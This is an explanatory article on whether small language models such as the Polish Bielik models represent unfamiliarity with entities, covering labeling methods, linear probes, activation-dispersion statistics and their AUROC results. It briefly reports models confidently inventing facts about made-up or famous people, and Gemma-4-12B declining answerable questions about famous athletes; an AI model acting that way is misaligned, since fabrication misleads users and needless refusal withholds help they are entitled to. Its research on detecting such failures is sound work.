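# Do small language models represent uncertainty about unfamiliar entities, and how is it measured?

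## What would it mean for a small model to represent that it does not know an entity?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Small language models have up to a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and can run on a single laptop or workstation. They store far fewer facts than the largest models, yet they usually answer questions about people and places that barely appear in their training text, and even about invented ones. Researchers have therefore looked inside these models for signals that distinguish names that training covered well from names that it did not.

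When asked for the freezing point of water on "Planet Xylon", which does not exist, a one-billion-parameter model such as Meta's Llama-3.2-1B tends to give a confident figure. The figure alone is little evidence of how the model produced it. The model may have processed "Xylon" just as it processes "Mars", or its processing may have differed from the moment the name appeared, even though it still gave a figure. A monitor could in principle detect such a difference before the answer begins, and further training could link it to an "I don't know", but if there is no difference, a monitor has nothing to detect yet.

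### How a prompt becomes a next word

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. "Water" is typically one token, while a rare or invented name tends to be split into several. The model then looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studies the Polish "Bielik" models. The smallest one studied has 1.5 billion parameters, and its vectors each have 1,536 entries and pass through 32 layers.

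Much later work relies on the description of this passage that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running vector, its residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds its output to the outputs of earlier layers, so what an early layer adds stays available unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. A trace of an unfamiliar name could therefore survive to the last layer or be canceled before then. The vector that a layer computes for one token is called an activation, or hidden state, and most research on unfamiliar entities measures activations.

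Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights for that token and all earlier ones, which sum to one, and copies in a mixture of their information in those proportions. Heads cannot use later tokens, so the vector for "Planet" contains nothing about "Xylon". The whole name can first register at its last token, the entity point. A measurement there reflects the name as the model has just read it, including its odd spelling. The other usual place to measure is the prompt point, the last token before the answer begins. By then, the heads may have copied over whatever earlier layers extracted from the name.

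The other half of each layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a list of values, one per neuron, that is typically four times as long. It then passes these values through a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original length.

The model converts the vector from its last layer into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The program then picks the most likely token or samples one according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

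Softmax produces token probabilities that always sum to 100 percent. None of that probability is reserved for "no idea", so a model can express ignorance only through ordinary tokens, which compete with those of every plausible answer. Softmax also discards information. For example, scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as scores of 2, 1 and 0. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) orders the places where uncertainty can be measured by this kind of loss. The outputs of the heads and MLPs determine the hidden state, which determines the token probabilities, which in turn determine how the meanings of possible answers are distributed, and each step loses some detail. In the paper's example, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, gives sampled answers to a maths question that agree with one another but are wrong, while its hidden state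 lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. Consistent, confident output is therefore not enough to establish what the activations contain.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

The Xylon answer combines an unfamiliar entity, a missing fact and a wrong answer, with no admission of doubt. "The model doesn't know" can refer to any of these. The ambiguity does little harm here because they all occur together, but in other cases one can occur without the others.

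A model can recognize an entity and still lack facts about it. Brzezinka found that small Bielik models identify Robert Lewandowski, one of the most famous footballers in the world, but also credit him with false achievements such as a world championship. His name is well covered in the training text, but the models lack an accurate list of his titles. A detector of unfamiliar names should therefore not flag him, although it should flag "Roman Lewandowicz", whom Brzezinka made up.

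A model can answer a question correctly without knowing the fact. For example, a model with no record of a tiny village with a Polish-sounding name can still infer from the spelling that it is in Poland. Wrong answers can also occur when the model does know the fact. If it assigns 80 percent probability to the right year and the program samples at random from the model's probabilities, one answer in five will be wrong on average, even though the model knows the year in any ordinary sense.

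Wrong answers also tend to come without stated doubt. The Bielik models gave direct assertions in all but three of 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, and two thirds of those answers concerned obscure or invented people. Gemma-4-12B, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, does decline questions, but it also declined in all five samples for 7 of the 42 *famous* athletes. Words of doubt may even be unrelated to the question. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) examines small models that haven't had the human-feedback training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One of them was trained on Classical Chinese, in which a minister says "This foolish minister does not know" as a courtesy. Hedging did not rise significantly on unfamiliar material in any of the languages tested. Some of those tests used as few as five questions of each kind, so they could easily have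 missed a modest effect, but they do show that a hedge is weak evidence of a model's internal state.

A study's labels therefore determine what it measures, regardless of the term in its title. A classifier trained on famous and invented names measures familiarity, while one trained on right and wrong answers measures correctness. Liang and colleagues make a related distinction between uncertainty and confidence. They define uncertainty as how dispersed the model's predictive state is. Confidence is the model's belief that its prediction is correct, so it can be checked against a true answer, whereas uncertainty cannot.

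### Missing knowledge and open questions

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains no matter how much one learns. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with two prompts. "Vänern is the largest lake in ___" has one natural continuation, Sweden, and a model that splits its probability between Sweden and Finland lacks a fact that more training could supply. "Vänern is ___" has many good continuations ("a lake", "located in", "known for"), and no amount of training will narrow them to one. The next-token probabilities can be equally spread out in both cases.

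There is a standard way to split the two on paper. Imagine many copies of the model, each with parameters that fit the training data about equally well. The spread of their pooled predictions, measured as entropy, is the sum of two terms:

total uncertainty = average spread within each copy + disagreement between copies

The spread within each copy's prediction is aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between copies is epistemic uncertainty. Suppose ten copies each give a different freezing point for Xylon with complete confidence. The pooled prediction has an entropy of log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, all of which comes from disagreement. If instead every copy spreads its probability evenly over the same ten ways to continue "Vänern is", the entropy is still 3.3 bits, but none of it comes from disagreement.

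Nobody can run this calculation exactly for a modern language model, because the space of possible parameters is too large. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses a small ensemble of models instead. It also replaces the two-way split with three sources of uncertainty (an ambiguous prompt, gaps in knowledge and the randomness of drawing tokens), but notes that these overlap in practice. The boundary between types of uncertainty also depends on what information the model is given, since adding a detail to the prompt can remove an ambiguity that no amount of training would resolve.

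Invented entities do not fit this scheme neatly. More text would supply the missing facts about an obscure village, but Xylon has no freezing point to learn, so in one sense the question can never be settled. A better-informed model would have learned that no such planet is on record, and it would shift its probability from numbers to a reply saying so. The original model's ignorance is therefore still epistemic, but the missing fact concerns whether Xylon exists rather than its freezing point.

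### Three tests of "represents"

In machine learning, people often call any internal vector a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science require more, and Harding turns their criteria into experiments in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. This section adapts those criteria to unfamiliar entities and adds another important one, which gives three tests of increasing strength.

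**The information can be decoded.** Researchers record activations for names with known labels, train a simple classifier (a probe) on some of them, and check it on the rest. Harding connects the probe's success to information theory. The information that activations *h* carry about a label *Z* is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

that is, the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations minus the uncertainty afterwards. A probe's expected error on unseen examples, measured as cross-entropy, can never be smaller than the uncertainty that remains. With equal numbers of famous and invented names, the label starts out worth one bit. A probe with an average error of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8. It does not show that anything else in the network reads them. The information may sit in a part of the vector that no later layer uses, or appear too late to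 affect the answer.

**The probe should detect unfamiliarity rather than surface features of the name.** Invented names may be longer than famous ones, break into more unusual fragments or contain rarer letter sequences. A probe that picked up only these differences would score well without measuring knowledge. Researchers can match the names on these features, or compare famous people with real but obscure ones so that neither set of names is invented. They also use control tasks, in which they give words arbitrary labels and check whether the probe learns those as easily as the real ones. If it does, its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the network. The evidence is stronger if the same signal works for athletes, cities and musicians. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes a similar requirement, uniformity across domains, for counting a representation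 as a model's belief, alongside accuracy, coherence and use.

One condition is that the model uses the information that an entity is unfamiliar. A probe cannot establish this because it only measures activations. Harding's criterion is to reduce the information that the activations carry about a property, leave them otherwise unchanged, and see whether performance on the task gets worse. This is hard to do because one vector carries many properties, so an edit that removes unfamiliarity may also damage how the model processes grammar or the question. Many experimenters instead add a direction, which is known as steering. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports that adding a familiarity direction at a single layer changed how often Gemma-4-12B refuses. Such a result shows that the direction can influence refusal, but it does not show that the model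 relies on the direction in ordinary operation or that the direction contains only familiarity. The test for unfamiliarity is therefore still needed.

A small model might use a signal that an entity is unfamiliar to choose a safe, generic continuation ("a Polish footballer who plays as a midfielder"), and never to decline to answer. The signal would still be helping it predict text, so the near-absence of refusals in a small model does not by itself show that the signal is unused.

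Harding also requires that the state be able to misrepresent. For example, an activation pattern might wrongly mark "Roman Lewandowicz" as familiar, perhaps because the name resembles a famous one, and this error would help explain why the model then invented a biography. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that this need not be a separate criterion, because representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success and failure. The dispute matters less for measurement than for explanation, since researchers can test decoding, specificity and use without settling it. Mistaken familiarity is still an obvious possible cause when a model makes things up.

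If a model passed all three tests, we could say that it represents an entity as unfamiliar. That alone would not justify calling the representation epistemic uncertainty, because a user needs to know whether the model lacks the specific fact, as Lewandowski's phantom title shows.

### Reading an AUROC

Most results on decoding are reported as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the score puts a randomly chosen famous name and a randomly chosen invented name in the right order.

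For his main comparison, Brzezinka used 42 famous Polish athletes and 42 invented ones. Matching every famous name with every invented one makes 1,764 pairs. His best label-free score for the 1.5-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.946, which means it ranked about 1,669 of those pairs correctly. Guessing would rank 882 correctly on average, for an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 1.0 would mean that some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly.

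The 1,764 pairs come from only 84 names, and one unusual name affects 42 pairs. The uncertainty is therefore greater than it would be with 1,764 independent pairs, and Brzezinka's 95 percent interval runs from 0.887 to 0.988. He also uses whichever direction of the score works better, so his figures cannot fall below 0.5.

AUROC does not depend on how common each group is, but this matters when building a warning system. Suppose a cut-off catches 90 percent of unfamiliar entities and wrongly flags 10 percent of familiar ones, and 50 of every 1,000 questions concern an unfamiliar entity. The system would flag 45 of those 50 questions and 95 of the other 950, so roughly two in three warnings would be false.

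## How do researchers decide which entities a model does not know?

To compute an AUROC, researchers must first sort names into those the model knows and those it doesn't. They can rarely look this up, because most developers do not publish their training text, and even a complete copy would show only how often a name occurs, not what the model retained about it. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as treating a name as unknown if it is made up or if few people read about the entity it refers to. A probe trained on these labels learns to reproduce them, including the wrong ones.

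### Invented names

The surest way to find an entity that a model doesn't know is to invent one. For his study of four Bielik models, Brzezinka chose 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), 504 in total. The famous names include Warsaw, Chopin and the ski jumper Adam Małysz. The invented names follow Polish naming patterns and split into roughly as many tokens as the famous ones. He filtered the candidates automatically, checked by hand for names that are easy to confuse with real ones, and looked up each invented city, writer and musician in a search engine. A few may still match real people, but he argues that this does little harm because the models are unlikely to know people that obscure.

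A model can be familiar with a name but not with the entity it refers to. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, checked how often this happens. They took facts about real entities, such as the birthplace of the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper, and had a language model replace each entity with an invented one of similar background. They then probed the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Because these models learned only from the Pile, a public collection of text, the researchers could count how often names occur in their training data. They did this for 1,000 names for each type of fact, half of them real. The median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name at most twice. The invented names of people in questions about birthplaces and places of death turned up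 most often in the Pile, and the probe also performed worst on those questions. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the reason may be that some of these names were labeled unfamiliar even though the models had seen them.

Their "known" group may be mislabeled too, because every real name counts as known, whether the model has 70 million parameters or 12 billion. The smallest Pythia models probably retain nothing about many of these people. Suppose a model has no more information about a fifth of the real names than about the invented ones. A detector that perfectly detected this lack of information would separate the other four fifths from the invented names but could only guess about the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and the shortfall would come from the labels. A probe could score higher only by using something other than the lack of information, such as the look of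 the invented names.

### Obscure and new entities

Brzezinka's 42 obscure names per domain belong to lower-league athletes, small villages, and minor writers and musicians. Since these names are real, odd spelling is unlikely to explain a difference between them and the famous ones.

The disadvantage is that nobody has checked what text the model was trained on. Brzezinka assumed that the models could not describe the obscure entities and had been trained on plenty of text about the famous ones. The second assumption can fail because an athlete who is famous in Poland may still be rare in a model's training text. It did fail when he ran the same list on the Gemma-4 models, whose training does not center on Polish. The version with about 4 billion parameters gave fully correct answers for only 3 of the 42 famous athletes, and the 12-billion-parameter version for 7, although these counts also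 depend on how the judge scores refusals. Brzezinka notes that some of the "known" athletes were borderline for Gemma.

Researchers can be more certain when they use release dates, because a model cannot have learned who sings a song that came out after its training text ends. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used 283 such songs to check internal features that respond to known or unknown entities. In Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, the feature for known entities activated for 22 percent of the songs. The feature may have been wrong, or it may have responded to a familiar title, since song titles often reuse common phrases and older titles. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the titles may overlap with the training text.

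New entities are still an attractive control because they have real names, but the model cannot have learned facts about them. However, researchers have to replace them whenever a model is trained on newer text. The known entities also have to come from an earlier period, so they may differ from the unknown ones in other ways, such as naming fashions.

### The model's own answers

The real-or-invented label is the same for every model. Ferrando and colleagues' main labels depend on the model under study. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. For players, the facts were birthplace, birth date and teams. For cities, they were country, population, elevation and coordinates. The researchers prompted Gemma 2 models to supply each fact and compared the answers with Wikidata, using fuzzy matching to tolerate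 small differences in wording. They then applied this rule:

- An entity is known if the model gets at least two facts right.
- It is unknown if the model gets every fact wrong.
- If the model gets exactly one right, they drop the entity.

Dropping entities for which the model gets only one fact right reduces errors from guessing. For example, a village does not count as known just because the model inferred its country from the spelling of its name. Some lucky guesses still get through. Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of films but guesses the genre correctly 40 percent of the time and the duration 10 percent of the time, independently, and gets everything else wrong. Under the rule, 4 percent of these films would count as known, 42 percent would be dropped, and 54 percent would count as unknown. A model can also know an entity but not the facts that Wikidata lists, in which case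 the entity is wrongly labeled unknown. Ferrando and colleagues accept both errors because they wanted a reasonable separation rather than perfect labels. Dropping entities also makes the remaining ones easier to separate than those a monitor would encounter in practice, where users also ask about half-known entities.

The scoring rule can greatly change which entities count as known. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had a larger language model judge them. All 42 athletes would count as known by fame, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter Bielik, a strict judge that required all five answers to be fully correct passed none of them. A softer judge required the right identity and sport and rejected major invented achievements, but tolerated omissions. It passed 6 athletes when all five answers had to be correct, 11 when four did, and 19 when three did. Part of the gap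 between the judges arose because the program cut answers off after 64 tokens and the strict judge made no allowance for this.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that labels based on a model's answers can also reflect properties of the questions. If an incomplete answer key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as an error. If a model does well on science and badly on history, a classifier can predict many of its errors from the topic alone, without detecting whether the model knows a particular fact. Question format has a similar effect, since guessing works far better with two options than with none. Ferrando and colleagues avoid much of this within each entity type because they ask the same questions about every entity of that type, such as every basketball player.

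Ahdritz and colleagues instead take the label from a larger model's confidence. This avoids the need for an answer key, but it makes the larger model the standard for what there is to know.

### Page views

Exposure to an entity varies by degree, but most of these labels have only two or three levels. Brzezinka therefore built a graded dataset for his twelve-model study. He collected Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians with articles in the Polish Wikipedia and divided each domain into deciles by page views over twelve months. Each decile has 30 entities, which makes 300 per domain and 1,200 in total. He also added 60 invented names per domain, 240 in total, after checking for existing pages with those titles and running full-text searches.

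Page views count human readers, not mentions in training text, so their usefulness depends on how closely the two agree. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) offers indirect evidence from 22 models by comparing entities' page views with the average log-probability each model assigns to the tokens in their names. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. This is a rough check because a name made of common parts can get a high probability even if the training text rarely mentions the entity.

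*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) directly counted mentions of entities in all 7.4 trillion tokens of the public training data for OLMo, a family of models. For each of five types of entity, it started with 5,000 random examples and kept the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. Page views correlated with mentions at 0.76 on average, but among the 200 rarest entities of each type the average correlation was only 0.10, and for people it was practically zero.

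The figure of 0.76 is also inflated because the sample contains only very rare and very frequent entities. A measure that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random would already reach 0.75. Page views are therefore good at telling famous entities from rare ones but nearly useless for ranking the rare ones, where a small model's knowledge is likely to run out. OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, ranked the rare entities somewhat better when asked which of two was more popular. Its ranking correlated with mentions at 0.28.

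In Brzezinka's dataset, a difference between the top and bottom deciles is therefore much easier to interpret than one between two neighboring low deciles. He notes that the bottom decile includes articles with no views, which page views cannot rank, and that his twelve-month window of page views is more recent than the models' training text. Mozafari and colleagues avoided the timing problem by ignoring views after OLMo's training data ends. Even the least-read entities in Brzezinka's dataset have a Wikipedia article, and models commonly train on Wikipedia, so a model has probably seen little, rather than nothing, about an entity in a low decile.

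### Unanswerable questions

Some researchers label whole questions instead of entities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, a widely used question set for testing whether models recognize the limits of their knowledge. The set contains 1,032 questions that three annotators all judged unanswerable, drawn from 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora. It also contains 2,337 answerable questions, chosen for being closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), the unanswerable questions include philosophical and purely subjective ones, speculation about the future, matters without scientific consensus, and problems with too many variables.

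Seo and colleagues object that these labels do not depend on the model being tested. SelfAware labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for a 1-billion-parameter model, a 70-billion-parameter model or a person, and learning more about mountains would not change the label. A classifier can therefore do well by recognizing the type of question, which Seo and colleagues regard as reading comprehension rather than self-awareness.

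Many of SelfAware's answerable questions come from trivia collections. A one-billion-parameter model will not know all the answers, but the questions are still labeled "answerable". *Abstain-R1* reports only how often a model declines the unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. SelfAware is still useful for testing whether a model declines questions that have no definite answer, but that is a different skill from recognizing unfamiliar entities.

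Part of this objection also applies to invented names. Nobody knows where Roman Lewandowicz was born, so that label is the same for every model. But the wording of the question does not reveal that he is invented, and a model needs some memory of which people exist to tell him apart from Robert Lewandowski. Success with invented names can therefore depend on stored knowledge, provided the names themselves do not look invented.

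### Five names under different labels

The table shows how far the rules diverge when applied to questions about where five athletes were born. Robert Lewandowski, Allan Peiper and Leo Barnhorst, an American basketball player of the early 1950s, are real. Roman Lewandowicz and Wilson Brown, a basketball player from an example by Ferrando and colleagues, are fictional. Barnhorst's label under the two-fact rule is a published result, while the fame and page-view entries are estimates.

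| Basis of label | Lewandowski | Peiper | Barnhorst | Brown | Lewandowicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or invented | known | known | known | unknown | unknown |
| Famous or obscure | known | debatable | unknown | no label | no label |
| At least two facts right | probably known | depends on model | unknown to Gemma 2 2B | no answer key | no answer key |
| Page views | high | middling | low | no article | no article |
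| SelfAware's categories | answerable | answerable | answerable | no category | no category |

Researchers cannot use release dates to label any of the five, because the real athletes began their careers long before the models' training text ends and the invented ones have no careers.

Nearly every rule classifies Lewandowski as known, but Brzezinka's strict test classifies him, like all 42 famous athletes, as unknown to the smallest Bielik model. Srinivas and colleagues count Peiper as known to every Pythia model, and also use him as their example of someone a speaker might know only as a cyclist. Wilson Brown has no biography to learn, but his name is hardly new to a model, because an American admiral in the Second World War had the same name.

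Barnhorst is the most important case for practical use, because users are far more likely to ask about people like him than about people who do not exist. A detector tested only on invented names has therefore not been tested on the cases it would mostly be used for. Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, got every tested fact about Barnhorst wrong, and its chat version gives his birthplace as Berlin. If the model's activations marked him as unfamiliar, that would be a mistake under the real-or-invented label but correct under the two-fact rule.

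## Can familiarity be read from the activations before the model answers?

Once researchers have labeled a set of names, they can check whether a model's activations differ between the labeled groups before it answers. Brzezinka compares two methods for this in the Bielik models. A linear probe learns from labeled examples which activations go with which group. Dispersion statistics need no training and measure only how evenly activity is spread across a layer's neurons.

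### The linear probe

For the Bielik model with 1.5 billion parameters, the procedure is:

1. Put a name into a fixed question, such as "Kim jest Robert Lewandowski? Odpowiedz jednym zdaniem." ("Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence.") Run the model over it once, without generating an answer.
2. Choose one token and save its residual stream before the first layer and after each of the 32 layers. This gives 33 vectors of 1,536 numbers each.
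3. Repeat this for all 42 famous and 42 invented athletes.
4. For one layer at a time, fit a logistic regression that predicts from the vector whether the name is famous or invented.
5. Use the regression to score names that played no part in the fitting, and compute the AUROC.

Logistic regression gives each entry of the vector a weight, adds up the weighted entries and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

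P(invented) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *h* is the saved vector, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. The weights define a direction in activation space, and a name's score depends only on how far its vector extends along that direction.

Step 5 is essential because a regression with 1,536 weights and only 84 names can nearly always separate the names it was fitted on, even if the labels are random. Brzezinka therefore penalizes large weights and uses five-fold cross-validation. He divides the names into five groups of about 17, fits the regression on four groups and scores the fifth, then rotates until every name has a score from a regression fitted without it. As a further precaution, Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, first compresses each vector to 16 numbers, using only the training names to fit the compression because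 information about the test names could otherwise leak into the probe.

Cross-validation guards against a probe memorizing individual names, but the probe can still learn the wrong property. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei's probe recognized questions about events after the model's training cutoff with 98.2 percent accuracy. A classifier using only features of the question itself reached 95.2 percent, mainly because such questions tend to mention a recent year.

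### Where to take the measurement

At the entity point, the probe uses the vector for the last token of the name. For "Roman Lewandowicz", this token is probably a fragment of the surname. A rare fragment has an unusual vector even before the first layer, so a probe here might separate the names by their fragments alone. Brzezinka got slightly better separation at the entity point than at the prompt point, but bases his main results on the prompt point because he considers it more conservative.

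The last token of the prompt is the same for every athlete, so the model starts from the same vector there. Any difference that a probe finds at that token in later layers must have come through attention heads, which copy information from the name. The heads can also copy traces of odd spelling, so probing at the last token reduces the risk of mistaking unusual spelling for unfamiliarity but doesn't remove it.

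A probe at the prompt point may detect what the model is about to write rather than whether the entity is familiar, because the final vector there determines the first word of the answer. Kazei trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-1.7B would decline a question or answer it wrongly. Its direction corresponded most strongly to the word "As", because nearly all of the model's refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Upcoming refusals cannot explain Brzezinka's results, since the Bielik models hardly ever refuse. But those models might still tend to begin their answers differently for famous and invented people, and a probe could detect that difference.

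### Two precursors

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a probe called KEEN to predict, from an entity's name alone, the share of questions about it that a model would answer correctly. The data covered 3,472 entities, with about five questions for each. They put each name after the phrase "This document describes" and took the vectors for the name's last token from three neighboring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. After rescaling and averaging these vectors, they fitted one weight per entry of the average.

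For entities outside the training set, KEEN's predictions correlated with the actual share at 0.60 in GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and at 0.58 to 0.68 across all six models reported. A correlation of 0.60 means the predictions account for 36 percent of the variation between entities. This is far from perfect, but the task is harder than separating famous names from invented ones.

Gottesman and Geva further trained LLaMA2, which they studied in 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, on Wikipedia articles about certain entities. The KEEN probe's scores for those entities rose, while its scores for others tended to fall. The spelling of the names had not changed, so the probe must have responded to something the model learned.

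Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, tested whether activations distinguish new queries from ones a model may have encountered in training. They asked Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for more details about BBC news stories. Half of the stories were from 2020, which the training text probably covered, and half were from 2024, after the model's release. A classifier using the activations at the last token of the query told the two groups apart with about 80 percent accuracy.

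Ji and colleagues matched the groups for length and meaning, but news topics change over four years, so the classifier may have partly recognized the period from the topics. The classifier was also a small neural network rather than a linear probe, so the result does not show that a single direction carries the information. Measuring before the model answers does save time. The classifier took 0.05 seconds per query, while generating up to 50 tokens took 3.37 seconds.

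### Measuring how widely activity spreads

A probe has to be trained on labeled names, which someone must collect for each new model. Brzezinka's dispersion measures are meant to avoid this training. They come from an analogy with physics, where a wave in a disordered material may stay in one place or extend through the whole material. He reasoned that recalling something stored might concentrate activity in relatively few neurons, while making something up might spread it more widely.

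The calculation uses the list of neuron values inside one layer's MLP, after the nonlinear function. If *aᵢ* is the value of neuron *i*, its share of the layer's activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

The shares sum to one. Brzezinka summarizes them with two statistics:

inverse participation ratio = Σ pᵢ²

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose a layer had only four neurons, with values of 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 12, so the first neuron has a share of 0.75 and the others have about 0.083 each. The inverse participation ratio is 0.75² + 3 × 0.083² = 0.583, and the entropy is 0.84 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If all four neurons instead had a value of 2, each share would be 0.25, the ratio would drop to 0.25, and the entropy would rise to 1.39 nats.

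Concentrated activity therefore means a high ratio and low entropy. One divided by the ratio gives the effective number of active neurons, which is 1.7 in the first case and 4 in the second. Doubling every value changes neither statistic, because the shares stay the same. Neither statistic depends on which neurons are active, so values of 1, 3, 1 and 1 give the same results as 3, 1, 1 and 1.

In real models, a few neurons can have enormous values for almost any input, and they would dominate both statistics. Brzezinka therefore clips values above the 99th percentile of each layer. He tested four clipping settings in the smallest Bielik model, using an earlier list of 41 athletes per group. The best AUROC for entropy ranged from 0.890 to 0.944, and his chosen setting gave the highest figure. Individual layers were much less stable. At layer 22, the best layer in his main test, clipping at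 the 95th percentile instead reduced the AUROC to 0.509, close to chance. There is a robust difference in dispersion somewhere in the network, but a monitor that relied on one layer could easily fail if someone changed the clipping setting.

Dispersion also depends partly on labels. Its formulas contain no trained weights, but Brzezinka used the labels to choose the best layer and the better of the two statistics. He also reports the AUROC in whichever direction gives the higher value, so a high AUROC could mean either that unfamiliar names spread activity more widely or that they concentrate it.

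### Famous and invented names in four Bielik models

The table gives AUROCs at the prompt point. In each cell, the first number is for the better dispersion statistic and the second is for the probe.

| Domain | 1.5 billion parameters | 4.5 billion | 7 billion | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 0.946 / 0.991 | 0.984 / 1.000 | 0.957 / 0.990 | 0.972 / 0.997 |
| Cities | 0.991 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
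| Writers | 0.978 / 0.991 | 0.971 / 1.000 | 0.946 / 0.988 | 0.972 / 0.999 |
| Musicians | 0.978 / 0.997 | 0.971 / 0.999 | 0.984 / 0.997 | 0.951 / 1.000 |

Even the smallest model separates the groups almost perfectly. For athletes, its probe orders all but about 16 of the 1,764 pairs correctly. Little of this accuracy comes from choosing the best layer. When Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the athletes and tested it on the other half, the probe still averaged 0.977 and dispersion 0.928. Obscure real athletes were no harder to tell from famous ones than invented athletes were, and dispersion reached 0.97 to 1.00 for them across the four models.

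The dispersion figures look steadier than either statistic alone. For athletes, entropy was at least as good as the inverse participation ratio in the three smaller models, but in the 11-billion-parameter model it fell to 0.896 while the ratio reached 0.972. Choosing entropy based on the smaller models would therefore have given a noticeably worse detector in the largest one.

Scores this close to 1.0 also can't show which model is better. The 11-billion-parameter model may distinguish degrees of familiarity better than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, but telling Robert Lewandowski from a made-up athlete is too easy a test to show it.

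The signal was weaker in the two Gemma-4 models. In the version with about 4 billion parameters, the AUROC for separating famous from invented names, averaged over the four domains, was 0.83 for dispersion and 0.85 for the probe. Both were 0.91 in the 12-billion-parameter version. Dispersion worked well for cities and writers (0.92 to 1.00) but much less well for athletes and musicians (0.66 to 0.87), whose fame is more often confined to Poland. Some of the "famous" athletes were borderline for Gemma, which fits the idea that the activations reflect what a particular model has learned.

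### Where in the network the signal appears

In all four Bielik models, the probe's AUROC rises steeply in the early layers and is close to its maximum from about 20 percent of the way through the network. In the smallest model, that is around layer 6 or 7 of 32. Most of the layers could therefore use this information, although the result does not show that they do.

Dispersion is less consistent across layers than the probe. It can separate the groups well at one layer and poorly at the next, though it tends to work best around the middle of the network. Entropy has strong layers between 48 and 77 percent of the way through all four models, but the inverse participation ratio has no range common to all four. The contrast with the probe suggests that the information is present in nearly all layers but changes how concentrated the activity is in only some of them.

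Brzezinka also used entropy to measure how evenly each attention head spreads its attention over the tokens of the prompt. Averaged over the heads of a layer, this gave an AUROC of about 0.88 for athletes in the smallest model, somewhat below the MLP statistics. That model has 384 heads, but only one or two were among the 20 best for all four domains, and the same was true of the larger models. Information about familiarity is therefore spread across many heads. A smaller group of heads might still produce most of the signal, since their effects would spread to everything downstream.

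Some summaries of the activations don't reliably indicate familiarity. Effective rank, which measures roughly how many independent directions the prompt's token vectors span, reached only 0.74 in the smallest model and varied from 0.67 to 0.94 across the four models with no clear pattern.

### Transfer between kinds of entity

A probe trained on athletes may have learned activations associated with sport, such as those for football clubs or Olympic medals, in which case it should fail on writers. Brzezinka therefore trained a probe on each domain and tested it on the other three without retraining.

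Probes trained on one domain transferred well to others. The mean AUROC over all pairs of different domains was 0.987 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.959 for the 4.5-billion, 0.919 for the 7-billion and 0.931 for the 11-billion. For transfer among athletes, writers and musicians, it stayed between 0.985 and 0.998 at every size. A direction learned from athletes therefore also separates famous writers from invented ones.

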